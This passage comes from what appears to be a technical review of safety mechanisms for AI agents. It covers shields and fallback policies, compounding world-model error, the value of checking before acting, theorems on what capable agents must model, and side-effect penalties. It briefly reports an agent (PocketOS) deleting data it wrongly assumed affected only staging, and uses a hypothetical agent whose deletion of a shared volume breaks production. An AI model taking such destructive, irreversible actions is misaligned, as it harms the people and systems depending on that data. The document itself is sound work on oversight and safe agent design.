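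In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replaced the emulator with a learned world model. Their fallback was a second policy trained only to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield sampled 512 continuations of 15 steps, and networks that estimate later violations extended the check to 30 steps. The shield allowed the action if no more than five of the 512 continuations failed. This was supposed to establish a 90% chance of staying safe, but by their formula, 512 samples provide only about 75% confidence in that conclusion, even if the model's predicted probabilities are off by no more than 0.3% at each step.

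The shield reduced violations during training in all five games tested, with one run per game. In *KungFuMaster*, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936. In the driving game *Enduro*, they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and two unshielded agents of other designs did better. The fallback was also learning from scratch, so it offered little protection at the start.

More recent work gives learned fallbacks a firmer basis. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 system, RECREG, trains its fallback to minimize the chance of ever reaching a violation, and counts a late violation as heavily as an early one. They prove results for an exact model, a learned model and no model, but only the result for the exact model guarantees safety from the start of training. *ProSh* (2025) also works without a model, using a learned estimate of the fallback's risk. *SiLR* (2026) uses neither a fallback nor a longer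 forecast. It simulates one step ahead for each tool call by an LLM agent that manages a power grid, and compares the violations on each branch of the grid. This takes little compute but can miss irrecoverable states.

### When stopping does the damage

The usual fallback for LLM agents is to block the action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that this is a safe default for rules that forbid something, such as sending personal data to strangers. Blocking doesn't work for a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A payment can't be taken back once it has gone out, and blocking all payments would also stop the agents that would have confirmed them.

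A data migration has the same structure. Suppose an agent moves a million customer records to a new database in batches, deleting each batch from the old one as it goes, while the company's application still reads the old one. If the shield stops the agent after 400,000 records, the application can't find 40% of the customers. Stopping is safe only before the migration starts or after it is complete. A strict shield therefore blocks the first batch, while one designed as if stopping were always safe can interrupt the migration and leave the application without some of its customer records.

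A fallback that moves the records back would make the intermediate states safe. It would have to work at every point in the migration and have permission to write to the old database. The company could give this permission to the shield alone, so the agent's reach does not grow. It could also reorder the work so that the agent copies all the records, then switches the application over, and deletes the old records last. If nobody changes the records during the copying, the agent can then stop at any point without harm.

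Blocking can also fail less severely. Anand and colleagues found that an agent may keep retrying a blocked call and never finish, so their shield suggests a next step and prevents the agent from ending the task while a duty is outstanding. *LEANGUARD* (2026) instead searches for an edit to the agent's call that preserves the user's intent and is provably admissible.

### Other actors and small safe sets

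R is reliable only if its assumptions about everyone else hold. The car's 25 metres are enough for a pedestrian who stands still. A cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s covers another 12.5 metres while it brakes, so the car needs 37.5 metres. If the cyclist doesn't stop, the car isn't safe even once it has stopped. Random disturbances are also a problem, and *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) states that they make it impossible, in general, to guarantee safety.

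A shield can treat other actors as adversaries and allow only actions that are safe whatever those actors do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes such a worst-case shield, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid the adversary. Assuming the worst makes R smaller. If any colleague of the tidying agent might point a program at any test volume at any time, a worst-case shield would have to block every deletion.

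Goodall's experiment with a simulated one-legged hopping robot shows how small R can get. The fallback was a simple controller that kept the robot balanced near one posture, and the shield simulated it for up to 100 steps. The robot never fell, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the fallback and the small size of the set that the program could verify. The computation required by exact methods for finding larger sets grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hopper has 11 variables, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²² cells.

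A software company can also withdraw the agent's permission to take actions that lead out of R. If the tidying agent can delete only volumes that no program will ever read, doing nothing is safe whatever it deletes, so the shield has no deletions to block.

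## When does looking further ahead stop helping?

If an agent has no safe fallback and keeps all its permissions, it needs a longer forecast. But each extra step makes the forecast less reliable and takes more computation, so beyond some depth, looking further ahead stops improving the agent's decisions.

### How errors build up

Suppose a world model has a 2% chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the other steps. A forecast of h steps is then entirely right with probability 0.98ʰ, so the chance of at least one error is 18% after 10 steps and 64% after 50. Because the model makes each prediction from the previous one, an early mistake carries forward. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this feedback as a reason locally accurate models still fail over long horizons.

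Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent has confused two volumes, its forecast is wrong from the first step, and its length makes little difference. Other errors are harmless, such as predicting the wrong wording for an error message.

The *simulation lemma* bounds how much such errors can distort a policy's value. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that if a model's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, every policy earns nearly the same in the model as in reality. Longer horizons require a closer match. For average reward per step, doubling the horizon in their proof requires errors a quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many observations.

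Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε_R be the largest error in an expected reward. For each state, add up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state, and let ε_T be the largest such total. Half of ε_T is then the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If V is a policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the model,

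|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The second term contains a square because the model can go wrong at any step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards. With 2% of the probability misplaced at each step and no reward errors, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, which is useless because no value can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr trace the problem to double counting, since a model can't misplace more than all of its probability. After t steps, the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which in this example is 0.98ᵗ. Using the overlap, they prove that

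|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

This lowers the two figures to 1.5 and 66. No better bound is possible under the same assumptions, because there is a case that reaches it: the real system stays in a good state forever, while the model gives it a small chance at each step of falling into a worthless one. The lemma treats model and reality symmetrically, so it also covers a real system with a 2% chance of permanent failure at each step and a model that omits it.

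A safety check that relies on a model to estimate the probability of permanent harm can become less reliable as it looks further ahead. If the model misplaces 2% of the probability at each step, its estimate can be off by as much as 18 percentage points over 10 steps and 64 over 50. Keeping the error below one point over 50 steps requires a model that misplaces no more than about 0.02% at each step.

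Searching for the best plan makes a model's prediction errors more harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 100 harmful plans would each finish a task faster than any safe plan, and the model wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 2%. The probability that it approves at least one is 87%, and an agent looking for the fastest approved plan will then choose a harmful one. Looking further ahead gives the agent more plans to search, so the model may wrongly approve more harmful ones.

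### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

An agent with an inaccurate model can get more reward by planning less far ahead, even if it has unlimited computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the discount factor the agent plans with, γ, from the one used to measure its success, γ_eval. A discount factor corresponds to an effective horizon of N = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.9 means about 10 steps and 0.99 about 100.

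Their explanation is overfitting. With γ = 0 the agent takes whichever action pays most immediately, and errors in its predictions of later states can't affect the choice. As γ increases, more policies could be optimal under some model of the world, so there are more ways for accidents in the data to select a bad one. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the value lost can be written as

loss ≤ (N_eval − N) + 2N² √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)),

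where n is the number of observations of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term N_eval − N is the cost of short-sightedness. The other term is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows at least with the square of the horizon.

For a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, N_eval = 100 and δ = 5%, where all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies count as possible, the bound is lowest at a horizon of 10 steps when n is about 11,000. It is lowest at the full 100 steps only when n reaches about 1.1 million, which is 100 times as much data. The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice, because with 11,000 observations it still allows a loss of 95 out of 100.

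The experiments showed the same pattern with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and let the agent learn from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. They also tested a planner that had an exact model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and that depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

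*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar result for learned models of four simulated control tasks. The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual horizon of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

These experiments measured reward rather than safety, so they don't show that short-sighted agents are safer. Jiang and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, not how long an action's effects last. If the tidying agent deletes *test-2* on Monday, a two-day horizon leaves Friday's failure out of the calculation but doesn't prevent it.

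A longer screening horizon has a different drawback, which is that it adds false alarms. If a check rejects every action for which the model predicts harm within h steps, increasing h never lets through an action that the shorter check would have stopped, but it blocks more harmless ones. If the model has a 0.2% chance at each step of predicting a harm that wouldn't happen, a 10-step check blocks 2% of harmless actions and a 50-step check blocks almost 10%. A horizon too long for choosing the best plan may therefore still be useful for rejecting dangerous ones.

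Methods that set the horizon automatically generally aim to increase reward. Jiang and colleagues chose the horizon by testing policies on data held back from training, and this came close to the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets it separately for each state, according to how much error accumulates nearby. Both approaches shorten the forecast where the model is poor, but an unfamiliar part of a system may be where a distant harm occurs.

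### How far language models can predict

Tests on ordinary computer tasks suggest that language models predict the next step fairly well and whole procedures less well. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models a screen and an action and asked which of two candidate screens would result. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the models had to write a complete plan for a task, only 50% to 65% of the plans matched the procedure in a tutorial. With access to tutorials, the figure rose to 85–95%. The comparison between predicting a step and planning a task is rough, because choosing between two screens is easier than writing a plan, and there were only 40 planning tasks.

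Mei and colleagues also varied how many steps agents imagined before choosing an action, from one to four. Without tutorials, the benefit levelled off quickly and success declined beyond two steps. With tutorials, success peaked at about three steps. These were older models, but newer ones did not automatically gain from looking ahead. On desktop tasks that had no ready-made tutorials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 46.4% of the time with lookahead but no tutorials, and 45.8% without lookahead. Tutorials compiled from other agents' runs raised its success rate with lookahead to 49.3%.

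Errors sometimes build up slowly. *PatchWorld* (2026) compared predicted and actual observations in text-based environments, using a word-overlap score on which 1 is a perfect match. The score for a language model's direct predictions fell only from 0.64 at one step to 0.59 at five, so most of the error was already present at the first step. The score for a simple world model written as a program fell further, from 0.56 to 0.40.

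In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to simulate four environments. Agents worked through tasks inside the simulation, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. With one of these models, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents acting directly in a household game, 91% in a science game and 92% in a text adventure. In an online shop, they succeeded only 67% as often.

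A per-step error rate can be misleading. In the text adventure, the model reproduced the next observation exactly only 71% of the time. If every mismatch had ruined the run, about 3% of ten-step runs would have survived, but many mismatches were just different descriptions of the same situation. In the shop, the model couldn't guess what a search would return. Supplying real search results at the start raised the figure for agents based on GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%. A company's servers are probably more like the shop than the household game, because other people and programs keep changing them.

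The most common remedy for compounding error is to replace predictions with real observations. The planner in *HaM-World* makes a new plan after every observation, so it never depends on an accurate forecast 20 steps ahead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes some methods that start many short forecasts from real states and others that predict several steps at once. But new observations help only while the agent can still affect the outcome, and even a perfect view of the system on Tuesday can't undo Monday's deletion of *test-2*.

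### What a check is worth

Even when forecasts are accurate, looking further ahead can take more computation than the benefit justifies. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved that planning time at each state must grow exponentially with the horizon unless the problem has special structure. The benefit can also stop growing. For a battery that buys and sells electricity, *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines an effective horizon beyond which even perfect information about the future adds no profit.

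Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general stopping rule in the late 1980s. An agent should treat thinking as an action and think only if doing so is worth more than it costs. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the cost of thinking:

VOC(c) = E[U(a_c)] − E[U(a₀)] − cost(c).

Here a₀ is the action the agent would take now, a_c is the action it would take after computation c, and U is how good the result is.

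Suppose the tidying agent can delete a volume and save the company 200. There is a 1% chance that the volume is shared storage, in which case deleting it loses the company 10,000. A check costs 5, catches 80% of such cases and raises no false alarms. Deleting without the check has an expected value of 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 98. The check cuts the expected loss from 100 to 20, which raises the expected value by 75, to 198 − 20 − 5 = 173.

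Whether the agent should check first depends on what it would otherwise do. If deleting the volume would save only 50, the agent shouldn't delete it unchecked, because the expected loss is larger than the saving. Checking first is still worthwhile, with an expected value of 49.5 − 25 = 24.5. If the deletion would save only 20, checking costs more than it gains, and the agent should leave the volume alone.

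The same calculation shows when to stop checking. In the example with a saving of 200, if the first check finds nothing, the chance that the volume is shared falls to about 0.2%. A second, independent check with the same catch rate would prevent an expected loss of about 16 and cost 5, for a net gain of about 11. A third would also cost 5 but prevent an expected loss of only about 3, so the agent should stop after two. If the second check relies on the same faulty information as the first, it isn't independent and may be worth nothing.

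An agent can also stop too early if it values computations one at a time. Forecasts for deleting *test-2* show no harm until the fourth day, so an agent that adds a day to its forecast only when the benefit of that day alone justifies the computation will stop before Friday. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the assumption behind looking only one computation ahead does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search while examining significantly fewer positions.

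Calculating the exact value of every possible line of thought is impractical. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved that even simple versions of the problem are computationally hard. *Learning to select computations* (Lieder, Callaway and colleagues, 2017) instead trains an agent to estimate the value from two bounds. The lower bound is the value of doing one more computation before acting, and the upper bound is the value of perfect information. In the deletion example, perfect information would prevent an expected loss of 100, so a check can't be worthwhile if running it loses more than 100.

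### Dangers the agent doesn't consider

The weakness of this rule is that the agent has to estimate the value of thinking with its own model. In the deletion example, the agent checks only if it believes the chance of hitting shared storage is at least one in 1,600. If the true chance is 1% but the agent puts it at one in 10,000, it values the check at −4.2 and skips it, although the check is actually worth 75. An agent that assigns the danger zero probability will never investigate it.

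The PocketOS agent may have made this mistake. If it was confident that the deletion would affect only staging, it had no reason to spend time reading the documentation.

Better training on the task may not close the gap. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may keep all the information needed to predict reward but lose a variable that distinguishes a safe action from a dangerous one. The tidying agent can predict exactly how much space each deletion will free even if its model leaves out the release program.

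One response is for the company to require the agent to treat every deletion as having at least a 1% chance of costing 10,000, whatever the agent believes, with the figures based on past incidents. The agent would then always rate deleting a volume unchecked as worse than running the check from the example first. But a check that uses the same model as the agent will miss the same dangers, so the check has to draw on something else, such as a record of which programs have read from the volume in the past month.

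A company can also make checks mandatory for a whole class of actions and skip the calculation. Li and colleagues tested this in their simulated shop, where checking out ends the task and can't be undone. Before every checkout, the agent had to simulate the result and could proceed only if the world model predicted success. With a limit of two checks per task, all seven agents improved, from 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 16 for GPT-4 Turbo.

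Allowing more checks sometimes helped less. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 18% of tasks without any checks, 33% with up to two, and 26% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its behaviour, so the world model's predictions fit that behaviour less well. Their world model had also trained on tens of thousands of runs in the same shop, and few companies could match that for their own systems. Someone also has to know which actions belong to the class a rule is meant to cover, because a rule that covers deletions does nothing about an email that persuades a colleague to delete something.

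Worst-case planning avoids estimating the probability of unfamiliar dangers. Kearns and Singh's algorithm counts a state as *known* once the agent has tried every action there often enough. It builds a reduced model in which every transition to an unknown state leads to a dead end that pays nothing. They prove that no policy earns more in the true version of this reduced model than it does in reality, so the pessimism never makes a plan look better than it is. (Their algorithm also sends the agent into unknown states to learn about them, which a safety system would have to leave out.)

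This protects the agent only from gaps that it can recognise. Kearns and Singh assume that the agent observes the complete state. If the tidying agent has deleted a hundred test volumes without trouble, it may count the situation as known, because nothing it observes distinguishes *test-2* from the others. If it treated every volume as possibly shared, it would be safe but could never delete anything.

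### When the required depth is out of reach

To act safely, an agent must forecast far enough ahead to cover the time a harm takes to appear, but its model may not be reliable that far ahead. Suppose the company accepts a 10% chance that a forecast contains an error. With a 2% error rate per step, the forecast can cover five steps. That is enough for *test-2*, which needs four. But a billing program may not read *test-3* until 20 working days after the agent deletes it, and a 20-step forecast has a 33% chance of containing an error. Keeping that chance to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.5% per step.

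The agent may be able to skip most of those steps. If it finds the billing schedule and sees that the program reads *test-3* once a month, it can predict the failure without simulating the days in between. This works for harms that follow a documented path, but not if nobody wrote the schedule down or if the outcome depends on what several people decide over the next month.

In those cases, the company has to change the actions available to the agent. It could let the agent disconnect *test-3* but require it to wait 20 working days before deleting the volume. If billing fails during that time, the agent can reconnect the volume and someone can run the job again. The agent no longer has to predict which programs need *test-3*, because it can see which ones fail before it deletes the data.

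## How much of the world does a capable agent have to model?

A company might hope to avoid a slow 20-day wait before each deletion by using an agent that already knows what its actions do. An agent that reliably completes long tasks presumably understands its surroundings to some extent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealized kind of agent and calculates how accurate its knowledge has to be.

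The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent sees the whole state. The agent receives a goal made up of subgoals in a fixed order. Each subgoal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of the goal, n, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault.

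The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a few of them. The definition places no conditions on how the agent was trained or whether it plans.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

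Suppose the tidying agent can restart a test server, and with probability P the server comes back with an error that the agent can clear. An observer who wants to know P gives the agent a goal. The agent must first open either file A or file B, then restart the server 50 times, clearing any errors in between. If it opened A, it succeeds only if there are at most k errors, and if it opened B, it succeeds only if there are more than k.

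The agent can't control the errors, so its best choice is to open the file that matches the more likely result. The observer starts with k = 0 and raises it until the agent switches from file B to file A. If P is 0.3, the chance of more than 14 errors is 55%, so file B is the best choice at k = 14. The chance of at most 15 errors is 57%, so file A is the best choice at k = 15. The observer therefore estimates P as 15/50, or 0.3. The observer only needs the agent's first action for each k, so nobody has to restart anything. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

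An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.2, it can choose the less likely result only if that result is at least 80% as likely as the other. In this example it has to switch at 14 or 15, so the estimate is 0.28 or 0.30.

Richens and colleagues proved that, in general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each restart adds two subgoals, one for restarting the server and one for the result. Counting the first action as one more, a goal with 50 restarts has depth 101.

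### Rare side effects

With n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.07 if P is 0.5. If P is 0.01, the bound is 0.014, which is larger than P, so the estimate could be zero.

In the restart example it would be zero. If each restart has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of no errors in 50 restarts is 61%, so the best agent bets on "at most 0" from the start. An agent that believed errors were impossible would make the same choices. The two agents first differ at 69 restarts, when at least one error becomes more likely than none.

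For a perfect agent, the bound falls below P only when n exceeds about 2/P, which is about 200 subgoals for a side effect with a 1% probability and about 40,000 for one with a probability of one in 20,000. Yet a 1% risk adds up quickly for an agent that repeats the action every day. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that is imperfect, or competent only up to a finite depth, may not have to learn some low-probability transitions. Competence at long tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about a rare harmful side effect. The theorem sets only a minimum, so the agent may still know about the side effect, for instance from reading the documentation.

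Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth 100. Deeper goals barely reduced the error further. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent without one would develop one.

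A low average error can also hide a large error in the one transition that matters. This environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and getting one of them completely wrong adds only 0.0005 to the average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has the same limitation, because it requires the agent to do well only on average and guarantees accuracy only on average. That paper and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) both cover agents that choose partly at random and extend the theory to agents that see only part of the state, as LLM agents usually do.

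An agent with a single job needs to know far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who knows nothing about an environment and then learns the best policy for one reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives the observer about 46 bits of information, or about a fortieth of a bit for each of the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities. A company that watches an agent do one job perfectly therefore learns almost nothing about whether the agent can predict the effects of using its other permissions.

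### Agents that look only one step ahead

In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a *myopic* agent can't be used to bound any transition probability. A myopic agent is optimal for goals that the next state must satisfy, but may fail at all goals that take longer.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any action is then optimal for any immediate goal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every value of P from 0 to 1. An observer who doesn't know whether the real environment is like this can't rule out any value. The choices do reveal an order, because an optimal agent picks one action over another only if the first is at least as likely to succeed, but both probabilities could be close to 0 or both close to 1.

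A myopic agent may still have an excellent world model that its choices don't reveal. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent is harmless. A myopic agent can delete a production database in one step. This matters because some researchers propose short-horizon training as a safety measure.

The result also depends on the kind of goal. Nayebi has an agent choose between betting that an event will follow some action and betting on a lottery with a known chance of winning. A good agent bets on the event whenever it is more likely than a lottery win, so varying the chance of winning reveals the event's probability, even if the event is only one step away. With 100 evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most half a percentage point. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by an average of 1%, the limit on the error rises to 14 points,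 which is too loose for estimating the probability of a rare harm.

### Certifying one transition at a time

The first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model for any failure rate below 1, if the goals are long enough. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is not optimal, and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then no failure rate below 1 holds at every goal depth. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee arbitrary accuracy for such an agent.

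In the proof, the agent must repeat a task at which it falls short of the best agent, returning to the start each time. The shortfall compounds with each repetition, as errors do in forecasts, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete the task once is less than half as likely to complete it 69 times in a row.

This limits what we can learn from longer goals. Suppose an agent's success relative to the best agent falls by 1% with each subgoal, so that 1 − δ = 0.99ⁿ. The quantity (n − 1)(1 − δ) in the first theorem then peaks at about 36, when n is about 100, so the bound never falls below 0.12 for P = 0.5 or 0.023 for P = 0.01, however long the goals are.

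Lu and colleagues therefore certify the agent's knowledge of individual transitions. In the restart example, they would offer the agent a choice between exactly r errors in m restarts and exactly r + 1. The larger number is more likely when P is above (r + 1)/(m + 1), so a perfect agent's choices place P in one of m + 1 equal intervals, and the estimate is the middle of that interval. The agent passes if the true P lies within the range that its choices imply, after an allowance for δ. For a transition that passes, with δ below 0.5,

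|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The error is of order 1/m plus δ, whereas the general bound in the first theorem shrinks only as 1/√n. With 50 restarts and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.0098 for any P, compared with 0.07 under the first theorem for P = 0.5. A perfect agent can still give the same answers for a side effect with a probability of 1% as for one that never happens, because the lowest interval runs from 0 to about 2%. Distinguishing the two takes 100 restarts.

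The certificate also requires the true P, or a good estimate of it. It can confirm that an agent's choices fit a risk the company has measured, but it can't reveal a new one. Measuring a rare risk takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a side effect has a probability below 1%, a company needs about 300 trials in which it never occurs.

Lu and colleagues' main experiments used transitions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the results don't cover rare side effects. With 100 trials per transition, 7% of the transitions passed at a δ of 1%, and 40% passed at a δ of 15%. In a maze with 625 squares, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops. They make no claim about what the agent knows about transitions that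 fail, since its poor choices there could come from either bad planning or a wrong model.

### Certifying only the dangerous transitions

A company doesn't need a certificate for every transition, because many actions can't do serious harm and the agent has no permission to take others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the first theorem for agents with a limited set of *affordances*, which are actions that do what the agent intends in a given state. An agent competent with these actions must have a model of their effects, but it doesn't need one for other actions.

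This suggests a rule for matching foresight to permissions. The company lists the actions that a set of permissions allows and the harmful results each could have, then grants a permission only if the agent has a certificate for each dangerous transition. If the tidying agent can delete only the three test volumes, the company has to check whether the agent knows how likely each deletion is to break production.

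Restricting the actions an agent considers can also make planning easier. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model plan how to move three blocks together on a simulated table. It found no successful plan in four simulated searches when it considered every action, but succeeded after an average of 2.75 searches when it considered only the actions it had judged feasible. But in a separate test with a perfect world model, a wrong list of feasible actions led to catastrophic failures.

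A list of dangerous transitions is just as easy to get wrong. Affordances describe what an action is meant to do, but the company is worried about the action's other possible effects. Someone has to know that the release program reads *test-2* before they can write a goal that tests whether the agent knows it. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

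Covering delayed harm takes more than one certificate. Deleting *test-2* on Monday breaks production on Friday, so the company has to check every step in between, including whether the agent knows that the release program will run. If the agent has a certificate for the deletion but not for the release, it may correctly predict that the volume will be empty and see nothing wrong with that.

### Actions that cannot be undone

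The most serious limitation is that the two theorems of Richens and colleagues assume the agent can get from every state to every other state. Lu, Khetarpal and their colleagues assume this too, as do Cifuentes and Nayebi in their proofs for fully observed environments. Nayebi explains that the assumption lets the agent carry out the tests from any starting point, and excludes environments with permanently isolated regions. A company that loses its only copy of a database enters such a region. In the setting that Thomas and colleagues used to define H*, a safety violation lasts forever, so the theorems don't apply to any environment where one can happen.

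The proof of the first theorem fails without this assumption, because the agent has to return to the same state after every trial. Suppose each restart of a server has a probability P of destroying it for good. The agent can attempt all 50 restarts only if the server survives the first 49. The chance of no failures is then (1 − P)⁵⁰, the chance of exactly one, on the last restart, is (1 − P)⁴⁹P, and more than one is impossible. The agent's choice between "at most k" and "more than k" therefore shows only whether P is above one half, so a perfect agent gives the same answers whether the risk is 40% or one in a million.

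Competence can still be evidence of safety if the harm would stop the agent from finishing its task. If every restart carries a 1% risk of destroying the server and there is a safe way to do the same job, an agent that takes the risk 50 times finishes only 61% as often as one that doesn't. An agent that fails only 10% of such tasks can't be taking the risk that often. But the tidying agent can delete *test-2* and carry on freeing space while production fails, so we can't tell from its success at tidying whether it foresaw the failure.

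Other methods can reveal what an agent knows about irreversible effects. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) doesn't assume that every state is reachable. If an observer knows the optimal actions for every possible reward that depends on the next state, the observer can work out all the transition probabilities in any state with at least two actions. Suppose an agent has a single choice between a sure payment of 1 and deleting a volume, which pays R if production fails. An agent that maximizes its expected reward deletes the volume once R times the probability of failure exceeds 1, so if it switches at R = 100, it puts that probability at 1%. This method doesn't require repeating the deletion, and Nayebi's lotteries also work without repetition.

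Both methods require the agent to be good at choosing correctly when it stands to gain from a disaster, which is an unusual task. Batra's proof requires the agent to be optimal for every reward. To find out how good the agent is, the company would also have to know the true probability of the disaster, which it can't measure on the live system when the action is irreversible.

The company can test the agent on a copy of the system that is reset after every trial. Every state may be reachable again there, so the theorems can apply, but they reveal only what the agent knows about the copy. If the copy leaves out the release program, the agent can pass every test and still delete *test-2* on the real system.

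## What do penalties on side effects require an agent to predict?

Shields and safety forecasts both start from a list of harms that someone has to write. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room may remember to forbid collisions with people but forget the vase on the floor. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that designers usually add such rules one at a time, which does nothing about effects nobody has foreseen or observed.

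An *impact measure* replaces a list of side effects to avoid with a general penalty on how much an action changes what can still be achieved. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it is penalized even if the list never included vases. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the problem into three parts: a baseline to compare the agent's actions with, a measure of the difference, and a world model that predicts the effects.

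### Penalizing lost options

*Relative reachability* is a measure of how much harder it has become to get to other states. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

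d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty.

Suppose the volume *test-1* can be connected, disconnected or deleted. The tidying agent can disconnect it, reconnect it or delete it in one step, but can't undo a deletion. With γ_r = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| To reach | From connected | From disconnected | From deleted |
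|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Disconnected | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the baseline is to leave the volume connected, disconnecting it has a penalty of 0.1/3, or 0.033. Deleting it has a penalty of (1 + 0.9)/3, or 0.633, which is 19 times as large. If a deletion earns a reward of 1 and the agent incurs the penalty once, it stops deleting the volume when β exceeds about 1.6.

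A simpler measure would be the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, 1 − R(s; s′). But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has to delete one volume gets no further penalty for deleting a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in gridworlds, small simulated grids where the agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the exact starting state became unreachable whichever way it pushed. With the simpler measure, the agent took the shortest route and wedged the box in a corner, while with relative reachability it pushed the box to where it could still be moved.

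*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i in addition to its real one, R. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn under R_i after taking action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

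scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),

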